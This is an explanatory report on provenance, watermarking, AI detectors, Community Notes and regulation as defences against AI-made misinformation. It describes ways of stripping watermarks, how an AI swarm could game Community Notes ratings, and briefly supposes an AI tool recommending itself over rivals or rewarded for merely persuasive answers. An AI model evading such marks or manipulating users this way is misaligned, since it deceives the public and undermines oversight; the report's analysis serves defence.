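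Companies are adopting the C2PA standard faster than its credentials are appearing in pictures. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance tests, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. In July, C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had joined its steering committee. AI Frontiers' *AI content must now carry a label* says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have indicated they will adopt the standard, which would help them comply with new labelling laws. Phones have been a weak point. In 2025 Samsung's Galaxy S25 added credentials to pictures edited with AI but not to ordinary photographs, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025).

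Because so few files are signed, credentials are more useful for proving that a picture is real than for exposing fakes. Kodera (2026, in Japanese) sees the standard's role shifting toward proving authenticity and discusses the wartime experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster. If a newspaper signs every photograph, readers have a way to reject forgeries that use its name.

Credentials can also endanger photographers and film-makers by revealing their names. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a film-maker enters her name when installing editing software and later wants to leak footage anonymously. C2PA's rules let people remove some sensitive details and call for signing to be optional, but World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that real products could override those protections. The night operator may decide not to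 send the newspaper a photograph if doing so would reveal his name.

### Proving that a record is old

A signature doesn't stop the signer from falsifying its own records later. Suppose the pump failed in October because the water company had skipped a repair in August. The company has its own private key, so it can write a new August log that includes the repair, backdate it and sign it.

A trusted timestamp makes this harder. In August the company sends the log's hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both. The service never sees the log. In October the company can't get an August timestamp for the altered version unless the service helps it cheat or someone steals the service's key.

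Public records reduce the need to trust one service. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking timestamps with hashes. From 1995 their company, Surety, printed a hash covering its customers' records in *The New York Times* every week. To rewrite one of those records unnoticed, someone would have had to change the printed copies in libraries and homes.

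An append-only public log does the same thing online. The log's software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. Changing any record changes the root. The operator can prove that a record is in the log by supplying the other hashes needed to recalculate the root from that record. This takes three hashes for a log of eight records and about 30 for a log of a billion.

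Suppose the waterworks adds the hash of its real maintenance log on 1 August, and the newspaper, a university and the regulator each save that day's root. In October the company produces its altered log. Nobody can find hashes that connect that log to the saved root, so the company can't pass it off as the August record. The company can add it as a new entry, but everyone will see that the entry dates from October.

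Public logs of this kind already help protect the web. Under Certificate Transparency, a system dating from 2013, certificate authorities publish the certificates they issue for websites. A bank, for example, can then search the logs for certificates in its name that it didn't request.

The operator of a log could still show one version to the newspaper and another to the regulator. The newspaper and the regulator would discover this by comparing their saved roots, but the housebound resident gets every root from her assistant, so she has no independent root to compare them with. A dishonest company could also log two August records, one with the repair and one without, and later reveal only the version that suited it. The regulator can prevent this by allowing only one entry per day.

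A timestamp proves only that a record existed by a certain date, not that its contents are true. Timestamps could still be very useful for older material, because a video whose hash somebody published in 2015 can't have come from a generator built in 2026.

### Watermarks in AI output

Watermarking marks AI output rather than genuine records. Google DeepMind's SynthID is the best-known system. For images, it uses one neural network to make tiny changes to the pixels as the picture is produced, and another to check for the resulting pattern.

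For text, the watermark affects the choice of words. A language model usually has several plausible next words. The software uses a secret key and the preceding words to give each candidate a score that looks random, and then favours candidates with high scores. Someone with the key can recalculate the scores later.

SynthID picks each word through a kind of tournament between candidates. A simpler scheme shows why this works. Suppose the key marks half of all words as "green" at each step, and the model favors green words. A person who doesn't know the key will use about 100 green words in a 200-word text, give or take 7. A text with 130 would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 texts, so it almost certainly has the watermark. The method works badly on very short texts and on answers that leave little choice of words, such as the name of a capital city.

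A detected watermark is good evidence that a particular company's AI produced or altered the material. A missing watermark proves very little, because the material may come from a model that doesn't add one. Ferrara notes that watermarks can help where one company controls the whole process but are easy to bypass elsewhere. Someone who runs an open-weight model can switch off the watermarking code.

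People can also remove watermarks, for example by having another model paraphrase watermarked text. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao and colleagues (2024) removed an image's watermark by adding random noise to the picture and using a generator to reconstruct a clean, similar-looking version. A guilty person can instead add a watermark to genuine evidence so that it can be dismissed as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. The water company could run the operator's genuine photograph through an AI editor, make a trivial change, and then point to the watermark as proof that the flood never happened.

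Even an accurate watermark can mislead readers about how much AI contributed. Anthropic introduced a text watermark in 2026 because of EU rules. Masnick objects that it puts someone who used AI to improve their English in the same category as someone who used it to deceive.

### Detectors and the base rate

A detector looks for signs of AI in the material itself, so it doesn't need anyone's cooperation. Developers train it on real and fake examples, and it gives each new item a score.

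Suppose a detector catches 95% of fake images and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. The Weirbridge feed runs it on a million images, of which 1% are fake:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Real | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flagged images, about 16%, are fake. The detector is as accurate as promised, but there are so many real images that it wrongly flags more of them than it catches fakes. If the newspaper's fact-checkers use the same detector on a pile of suspicious images, half of which are fake, 95% of the images it flags will be fake. A platform that deleted every flagged image would mostly delete real ones, but a fact-checker could reasonably treat a flag as a reason to look more closely.

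Detectors also perform worse outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested open-source detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. Their scores were about 50% lower for video than on earlier benchmarks, and almost as much lower for audio and images. Commercial detectors did better but didn't match human forensic analysts. Both fakes and detectors have changed since then, but detectors still learn from old fakes and have to judge new ones. In the Uravation count, a detector that judged images by their appearance gave a high AI score to only 39.9% of the images whose files recorded the use of generative AI.

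Warning labels help people detect AI videos a little, but most people still miss the fakes. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), Lewis and colleagues found that a label raised the detection rate from 10.7% to 21.6%.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

None of these methods would expose an AI swarm whose accounts post only text, because the problem there is who is posting. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a way for people to prove online that they are human without saying who they are. It could work like this:

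1. The resident visits an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that she is a real person and that she doesn't already have a credential.
2. Her phone creates a secret key, and the issuer adds a matching entry to its list of valid credentials.
3. When she joins the Weirbridge feed, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows she holds a key on the list without revealing which one.
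4. Her phone also sends a code calculated from her key and the feed's name. She would get the same code if she tried to open a second account there, so the feed can refuse it. Other sites get different codes, so they can't use them to link her accounts.

The proof shows only that someone with a valid credential opened the account. That person could still lie or let an AI agent write the posts.

She could also sell the credential. If people will sell theirs for $50, a thousand would cost $50,000, and the Russian operation's monthly budget of $1.25 million in 2016 would have bought 25,000. That would be an obstacle for a prankster but manageable for a state. In 2023 there was already a black market in credentials from Worldcoin, a company that issues them after scanning people's irises. Expiry dates and repeated checks would make bought credentials less useful, but they would also make honest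 people prove themselves more often.

The proposal protects users from websites better than from issuers. An issuer has to know who has already received a credential, and may keep identity documents or biometric data to do so. A government that was the only issuer could shut out a critic by refusing to renew her credential. Having several issuers reduces that power but lets some people collect several credentials.

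Parts of the system have come into use since 2024. Worldcoin, now called World, opened iris-scanning sites in six American cities in May 2025. That month a Kenyan court ordered it to delete biometric data it had collected in Kenya, and Indonesia suspended its service. In July 2025 Google released zero-knowledge software that lets people prove their age without revealing their identity. EU law requires member states to offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. These wallets could provide a basis for personhood credentials, although their main purpose is to prove who someone is.

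### If AI breaks the mathematics

Signatures are secure only if nobody can calculate the private key from the public one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) showed that AI can find flaws in such schemes that human experts have missed. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model spent 60 hours attacking HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, but the model found a symmetry in its mathematics that nobody had exploited, which cut the effective key size in half. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer.

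The attack didn't break any signature in use. HAWK was only a candidate for a US standard, so nobody had deployed it, and the attack relies on a feature specific to HAWK. Larger HAWK keys also remained impractical to attack.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they withheld their methods. The statement doesn't identify a signature scheme, specify how much easier an attack has become or include a forged signature, so it doesn't show that any current signature scheme is broken.

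Some experts suspect it is more serious than that. Three days earlier, the NSA had told operators of US national security systems to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) noticed that the agency wanted operators to look for certain elliptic curves, the mathematical structures behind many signatures, but accepted larger curves and RSA, an older method, as stopgaps. He concluded that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The security researcher Steven Bellovin reached a similar view in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026).

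This inference is reasonable, but the NSA's list is weaker evidence than it looks. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the guidance doesn't describe the listed methods as broken or weakened, and that none of them is approved for national security systems anyway. According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says it received a briefing, went further than Valsorda and told people to assume that RSA is affected too.

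docs.rs' *Cryptographic library support* lists seven signing methods in a C2PA software library for content credentials. Two use 256-bit elliptic curves, the other five use larger curves or RSA, and none is designed to resist quantum computers. If the 256-bit curves were broken, a forger could calculate the private key of a camera that used them from its public certificate, then sign fakes without touching the camera. Revoking one certificate wouldn't solve the problem, because every camera that used those curves would have the same weakness.

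Post-quantum standards already exist to replace older cryptography. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, says it remains confident in its standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings don't affect those standards. A separate theoretical result from Anthropic has lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind some of the standards. Bellovin thinks that result matters little in practice for now, because using it would take a quantum computer larger than the universe. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued in July that AI had become good at attacking cryptography at the best possible time, when the world was already replacing its old methods.

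Old signed records can still serve as evidence after forgery becomes practical if people log their hashes publicly beforehand. This works because hash functions don't depend on elliptic curves or RSA. If the waterworks puts the hash of a signed log, including its signature, in a public log today, and someone learns to forge that kind of signature in 2028, the entry will still show that the signature existed two years earlier.

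## Institutions that keep reports checkable

A public log can reveal that the water company rewrote its August record, but only if somebody compares the two versions and can tell the town. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines epistemic security as a society's ability to avert threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. By this definition, a town can be secure even if some residents believe false things, as long as people can find and correct the errors.

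Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR means global catastrophic risk), argues that societies need more epistemic security than they used to in order to cope with the crises they face, though she doesn't claim that the present situation is dire. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, gives an example of how easily a crisis can start. In 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, a British bank that was solvent. The rumours seemed plausible because the bank's share price really was falling.

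### Journalists and investigators

A careful newsroom that receives a video of the flooded pump room looks for the person who filmed it, asks for the original file, compares the room with older photographs and phones the waterworks. Open-source investigators do similar work with public material and publish their evidence so that others can repeat the check. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, the investigative group Bellingcat used photographs and videos posted by local people to trace the launcher to a Russian brigade. Readers who distrusted Bellingcat could compare the buildings in the pictures with satellite images. A Dutch-led team of official investigators reached the same conclusion as Bellingcat in 2018.

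Verifying reports is slow and expensive. Şimşek argues in *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI* that AI has made falsehoods cheaper to produce, while verification still costs a lot. News organisations pay for verification, but platforms and AI assistants get much of the attention and revenue.

Fact-checkers also have trouble reaching the people who need them. More than half of American adults had never visited a fact-checking website, according to a 2017 study cited in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024). In other surveys, half of American adults, and 70% of Republicans, thought fact-checkers were biased.

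### How Community Notes works

Community Notes, a system on X, is meant to solve both problems by putting corrections under misleading posts and letting users decide which ones appear. Contributors propose short notes, and other contributors rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

The software counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and looks for the numbers that best fit a formula. Slightly simplified, it is:

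predicted rating = baseline + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so nobody has to declare one. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the inferred viewpoint closely matches left-right politics in practice. In the data that Chuai and colleagues collected in 2024, a note needed a helpfulness score of at least 0.4 to appear.

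Suppose 90 supporters of the Weirbridge mayor (viewpoint 1) and 10 opponents (viewpoint −1) rate two notes, and the baseline is 0.2:

| | Supporters who find it helpful | Opponents who find it helpful | All raters who find it helpful | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.3 |
| Note B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.6 |

Note A would win a simple vote, but the formula attributes much of its support to slant (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for supporters, and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for opponents), so only Note B appears.

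The score measures agreement, not truth, so an accurate note that clears the mayor will stay hidden if her opponents refuse to accept any such note. The rule also assumes that the raters are separate people. The operator of an AI swarm could build up accounts with opposing rating histories and then have both sides approve the same note.

The notes that get through seem mostly accurate, at least on one subject. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a study in which 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were judged entirely accurate. That study came out before AI could write notes.

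### Good notes that arrive late

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from 2023. It compared each post that received a note with a weighted mix of similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. After a note appeared, reposts were 46.1% lower than they would otherwise have been, but the reduction over the post's whole life was only 11.6%.

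Chuai and colleagues studied 237,677 posts from 2022 to 2024 by a different method and found a similar gap. Notes reduced reposts made after the note appeared by 62.0%, but total reposts by only 15.3%. In both studies, the figures imply that only about a quarter of the reposts were still to come when the note appeared (11.6 / 46.1 and 15.3 / 62.0). The median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, while posts with notes typically got half their reposts within about six hours. Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes appearing two hours after the post would have cut total reposts by 53.1%.

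Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes for X's owner, quote the 46% and 62% figures but not the smaller ones, which are a better guide to how much the system protects people.

### AI takes over much of the writing

X has let AI write Community Notes since September 2025, but only people can rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labour. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in about a year.

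*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found that 18.0% of AI notes appeared, compared with 8.9% of human notes. The gap was wider on politics, at 15.8% against 5.7%. But AI writers can pick posts on which a note is likely to succeed. For a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum liked the AI notes better on average, though the advantage was small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

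The AI writers' most common fault was correcting things that didn't need it, including jokes. In R Street Institute's data, raters called the note unnecessary in half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes.

AI hasn't removed the delay, because people still have to rate the notes. In June 2026, the median post was about three hours old when it reached the largest list available to AI writers. R Street Institute found that notes then took a median of about six hours to get a verdict. Adding the medians gives a rough estimate of nine hours, by which time most reposts have probably happened.

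Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the visible Community Notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Note-writing was already uneven in 2024, when the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of helpful notes, as Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reports. But at least 30,000 people were writing notes each month, so that 1% was at least 300 people.

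By June, X's own AI writer, which uses Grok, was writing 52% of the notes shown. Elon Musk's company therefore drafts most of the corrections on a feed it owns. Human raters can reject a slanted note, but they can only rate notes that have been written. If the company's AI ignored falsehoods from one side, every note it did write could still be accurate.

Other writers can fill such gaps, and 30% of the posts with a visible note in June had no AI proposal. X also publishes the notes, the ratings and the code, so outsiders can look for a pattern. Indicator reports that Meta and TikTok copied the idea but made their data less open.

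### Looking inside platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create for elections and public debate, pay for a yearly independent audit, and share data with researchers approved by regulators. Since October 2025, those researchers have been able to request data that isn't public. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

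A right of access would have helped with the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which depended on Meta's cooperation. The more obvious weakness of audits is that the platform chooses and pays the auditor, but they are also infrequent. If the owner of the Weirbridge feed changed a ranking weight for the week before an election, an auditor arriving in spring would need a reliable history of every change to detect it.

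Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, which would make the public less dependent on AI companies' own reports of covert campaigns. It would be a network of universities, charities and international bodies that agree on standards of evidence, combine technical data with journalism and whistleblowers' reports, and publish verified accounts of incidents. Regulators could use its findings, but it wouldn't impose penalties itself.

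Schroeder and colleagues also want platforms to look for suspicious coordination, so that nobody has to rule on whether each post is true. But real people coordinate too. If 300 Weirbridge parents paste the same demand for clean water into the feed on one evening, a detector might flag them and miss a well-disguised swarm. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell the two apart. They want platforms to disclose when they flag an account and to have a process for dealing with mistakes.

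They also suggest optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let each user decide whether to hide them. A swarm could also attack the shields by falsely reporting its opponents.

Platforms have a reason to act slowly against fake accounts, which inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest financial pressure, such as barring platforms that don't comply from app stores or advertising markets.

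### Duties on AI makers

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake of real people, places or events has to disclose it. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the rules took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, so it is much too early to measure the effect. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says that material circulating before August doesn't need a mark.

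The European Commission has also published a voluntary code with practical steps for companies. Faegre Drinker (2026) says the code generally calls for several layers of marking, which makes sense because people can strip out a single watermark or credential.

AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a label too, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* says that media organisations may rely on their existing editorial procedures to meet these conditions. This spares newspapers from labelling every article that software helped to edit. The articles by Iran's invented journalists probably wouldn't have needed a label either, because real editors had accepted them.

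Labels don't address persuasion by an AI that is openly identified as one. The EU's separate code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly addresses this. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four major risks, including harmful manipulation. The code focuses on large-scale or high-stakes cases, such as a model that could distort the beliefs of a whole population or of important decision-makers.

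AI companies have disagreed about how to handle the risk of AI persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards they trigger. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

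OpenAI's approach is suited to catching covert campaigns by customers, and its investigators have caught several. It protects less against danger from inside the company, because the investigators work for the people they would need to investigate. Google DeepMind's approach requires a good test of manipulation, which is hard to design. In its researchers' experiments on public policy, manipulative tactics added little to a model's persuasiveness, so counting them would be a poor way to find the most dangerous model. Neither framework restrains someone who trains an open-weight model to be persuasive and runs it privately.

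### Keeping several sources alive

Rules for one company matter less if people can check its answers elsewhere. But several AI systems may use the same sources, as the four Norwegian newspapers did. The R Street Institute found that AI note writers often cited Reuters, the BBC, AP and a few fact-checking sites.

Reviving local news is one of seven priorities that Seger draws from workshops where 30 experts discussed hypothetical crises. A real local newspaper would make an invented one easier to spot. Şimşek points out that most of the money AI companies pay for news goes to large publishers, and discusses levies, subsidies and rules requiring assistants to link to their sources. Public money could keep the Weirbridge newspaper open, but the government could then punish the paper by cutting its funding. A fixed formula for payments would be safer than letting a minister choose who gets them.

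Independent publishers can also catch errors that an AI company misses. Apple suspended its AI summaries of news alerts in January 2025 after the BBC complained that the summaries had attributed false stories to the BBC. Archives in several countries would provide a similar check on older reports.

Courts, legislatures and journalists may also need capable AI of their own. Suppose the water company uses AI to produce 40,000 pages of technical evidence. At two minutes a page, a judge would need about 33 working weeks to read it. An AI from a different supplier could compare the pages with the sensor logs and show the judge the contradictions. But a supplier with a stake in the case could slant the results, so the court would need at least two models and enough staff to check their main findings by hand.

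### AI tools for finding the truth

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* is optimistic about AI tools that help people work out what is true. As AI does more of the research and programming, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. Forethought expects that building useful tools will eventually be easier than getting people to trust the right ones.

Trust is easiest to earn where people can check the results. If a forecasting tool gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 of them should happen, and anyone can count them. No similar count can show whether the tool summarised the case against the mayor fairly. Training it on what users find helpful could reward answers that are merely persuasive, a problem Paul Christiano described. X's AI writer faces a version of this problem because it learns from notes that raters liked, though those raters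 at least come from opposing sides.

Forethought's other main worry is that people will come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust, and that the tool will then recommend itself over its rivals. Someone with an agenda could build such a tool, but a mediocre product that arrived early might have the same effect. If everyone used the same tool to detect manipulation, whoever controlled it would be well placed to manipulate them.

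Forethought recommends tools that outsiders can inspect and developers whose incentives match the public interest. Organisations with little money could test other people's tools, which costs less than building their own. These are sensible measures, but an inspection helps only if the tool behaves the same way afterwards. People would still need reporters and records that don't depend on the tool.

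### The power to suppress manipulation

A body with the power to suppress manipulation can also use that power against dissent. In March 2022, days after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia introduced prison sentences of up to 15 years for spreading false information about its armed forces, and the government decided what counted as false. That July, a court sentenced Alexei Gorinov, a Moscow councillor, to seven years for criticising the war at a council meeting.

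Looking for coordination doesn't remove this danger, because protesters have to coordinate too, and police could use the data that might expose a swarm to find out who organised a march. Requiring people to prove their identity would make fake accounts harder to run, but it could expose a whistleblower at the waterworks. The danger also exists in democracies. Schroeder and colleagues note that politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading material, so the people writing the rules may want to protect their own campaigns. The researchers also warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish particular platforms.

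Schroeder and colleagues consider defensive AI agents, which would answer a manipulation campaign with accurate messages, the riskiest of their own proposals. A government could use the same agents to praise itself and drown out critics, so the researchers would allow them only under independent oversight, with public criteria for what counts as manipulation and a clear label on every message. The agents would act only after someone had verified a campaign. These limits would reduce abuse but also slow the response, which matters if a false rumour is causing a bank run.

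If nothing is done, the owners of feeds and assistants keep the power, and voters can't remove them. The least dangerous safeguards are probably those that add information without deleting anything and publish the evidence behind each decision. Community Notes leaves the original post in place, and an AI shield lets each user choose what to hide. The Observatory would spread its work across many institutions and collect as little private data as possible.

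Even these limits depend on courts and journalists who can enforce them. If the mayor of Weirbridge appointed both the local observatory's staff and the judges who heard complaints against it, she could have the parents' protest classified as a swarm, and they would have nowhere to appeal.

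## How to assess a claim that AI controls or has faked the news

If the mayor called the parents' protest an AI swarm, anyone who believed her would be dismissing real people as fakes. Ferrara calls this habit cynicism, and calls the opposite habit of believing fabricated stories credulity. Ferrara thinks both make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can benefit from calling genuine evidence an AI fake. In 2019, Chesney and Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend".

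*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as the probability people assign to a genuine recording being fake. Suppose someone records the mayor admitting that she hid the leak, and she says AI made the recording. She starts with a 5% chance of being believed if residents think 5% of such recordings are fake, and a 50% chance if they think half are. Digital signatures would remove most of the dividend on signed recordings but raise it on unsigned ones. Once most genuine recordings are signed, the night operator's unsigned phone video would be easier to deny.

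In court, claiming that evidence is fake can help a defendant even if the judges eventually reject the claim. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying the audio is a clone. The prosecution may then have to take months to prove that it isn't.

### Does crying "fake" work?

The main evidence comes from five experiments in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024). Over 15,000 American adults read about or watched videos of real scandals involving four politicians. Some then read a statement in which the politician called the story fake and either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed political opponents.

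Both versions of the false denial worked against text reports. In one experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. Across the experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. Even people from the other party became slightly less opposed to the politician.

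Calling a video fake failed to raise a politician's support in three of four tests. In the fourth, run in November 2022 just after an election, a denial that attacked opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues also found that a fact-check can erase the support gained from a false denial.

It is less clear whether the denials changed what people believed had happened. In the experiment with the most direct question, the share of people who believed the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%, but earlier experiments with a vaguer question found no significant change. Some people may like a politician for fighting back even if they don't believe the denial.

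The video tests date from 2021 and 2022, when fakes were worse and fewer people had heard of them. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a later test, run in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Each person watched a genuine clip of an American politician slurring through a speech, supposedly drunk, then read a statement in which the politician either falsely called the video a deepfake or apologised. Participants rated the politician's leadership ability at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale after the false claim and about 3.0 after the apology.

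This result does not necessarily reverse the earlier one, because the comparison is different. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, and no group saw the video without a response, so part of the gap may be a penalty for confessing. Doubt about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the gap. The experiment is good evidence that lying works better for the politician than apologising, but weaker evidence that a lie can undo the damage from a video.

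People also dismiss real videos as fake without being prompted. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) reports that Americans often mistook genuine scandal videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party.

The excuse can fail badly outside the laboratory. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol, who falsely said in July 2023 that AI had produced a leaked recording of him. Among 105 of the most-liked replies, only 1.9% agreed with him. Many of the others pointed to inside jokes and overlapping voices that they thought AI couldn't imitate. That argument would be much weaker now. The finding is also limited because people who reply to politicians online aren't typical of the public, and Ardol already had a poor reputation.

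### Warnings that make people doubt true news

Teaching people about AI fakes can push them towards cynicism. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed some of 897 Canadian adults a short video about how AI tools can produce political disinformation. Everyone then judged eight news items, four genuine and four AI-made. The video raised the odds of calling an item fake by 16%, roughly a move from 50% to 54%, for both genuine and AI-made items. People got no better at telling them apart. The effect was small enough that another statistical test of the same answers didn't detect it.

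Labelling content as AI-generated can also make people doubt true information. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found in experiments with 4,976 people that the label made headlines seem less accurate, even when they were true or written by humans. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found the same for true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. The labels also made people more likely to believe misleading images without labels, perhaps because they assumed the platform would have labelled anything false.

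But people don't always turn away from the news when they trust it less. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 17,199 readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, nearly all of them subscribers. Half took a quiz on picking out AI-generated pictures and got only 28% of the answers right. The other half took an easier quiz about current affairs.

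The AI quiz lowered trust in news outlets, including the newspaper that ran it, by 0.05 standard deviations. Yet daily visits to the newspaper's site rose by 2.5% over the next three days, and after five months about a third fewer subscribers had cancelled. Campante and colleagues suggest that a reliable source becomes more valuable as its alternatives get worse, even if people trust it slightly less. This is encouraging for a respected newspaper with loyal readers, but it may not hold for people who never had a source they trusted.

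### Six questions

A reader needs a method that guards against both mistakes. These six questions work for most claims that AI controls or has faked the news:

1. Which grade of control does the claim assert, and over which channel? "AI controls the news" can mean anything from spam on one feed to the capture of every newspaper.
2. Who is the controller? It is much easier to check a claim about a named firm than one about "them".
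3. Is the evidence about production, reach or effect? The Pravda network produced a vast number of articles that few people read. Full Fact's figure of nearly a quarter describes what its staff check, and says nothing about how many minds the fakes changed.
4. What would we expect to see if the claim were false? If the answer is "exactly the same things", the evidence leaves the odds where they were.
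5. Do the sources trace back to one origin?
6. Who gains if people believe it? A motive doesn't refute a claim, since true claims benefit people too, but it shows where to check harder.

The answers rarely justify a plain yes or no, so the verdicts below use five grades: very unlikely (under 5%), unlikely (5% to 30%), unsettled (30% to 70%), likely (70% to 95%) and almost certain (over 95%). These verdicts are judgements, and a reader who weighs the evidence differently could reasonably move some of them by a grade.

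### "90% of online content will be AI-made by 2026"

ZINE, a newsletter about culture, repeated this claim until a reader objected. Its writer then traced the figure to Harrison's *Experts*, on the news site Futurism, which had taken it from Europol, the European police agency. Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022) says that "experts estimate" the figure, but its footnote cites only a 2020 book by the writer Nina Schick. All three publications therefore rely on the same source for the figure, which is a forecast.

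The claim also became more certain as it was repeated. Europol wrote that "as much as 90%" of content "may be" synthetic by 2026, and Futurism changed "may be" to "will be" in its headline. Europol added that most synthetic media would serve harmless purposes such as gaming. The claim is therefore, at most, about pollution of a channel as vague as "online content", not control of it. It doesn't identify a controller, and it covers what is produced, not what people read or believe.

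Measurements from late 2026 are far below 90%, as we would expect if the forecast were wrong. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages, corrected for the mistakes of AI detectors, and estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, and at that rate would reach 90% in about 2034.

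The share is higher among new English-language articles, at around half according to the marketing firm Graphite. Visokay and colleagues note, however, that Graphite's figure levelled off between early 2025 and early 2026. Nobody has a comparable count for all images, videos and private messages.

The claim is very unlikely to be true of online content as a whole, and it is false for text on web pages. It may have spread so well because an alarming number attracts clicks and helps sell books and detection software.

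### The dead internet theory

The dead internet theory comes from a January 2021 post on a small internet forum. It holds that the internet "died" around 2016, that bots and AI have replaced most of the people on it, and that the US government and large companies use them to manipulate everyone else. The evidence about how much of the internet is bots and AI is very different from the evidence for a plan to manipulate people.

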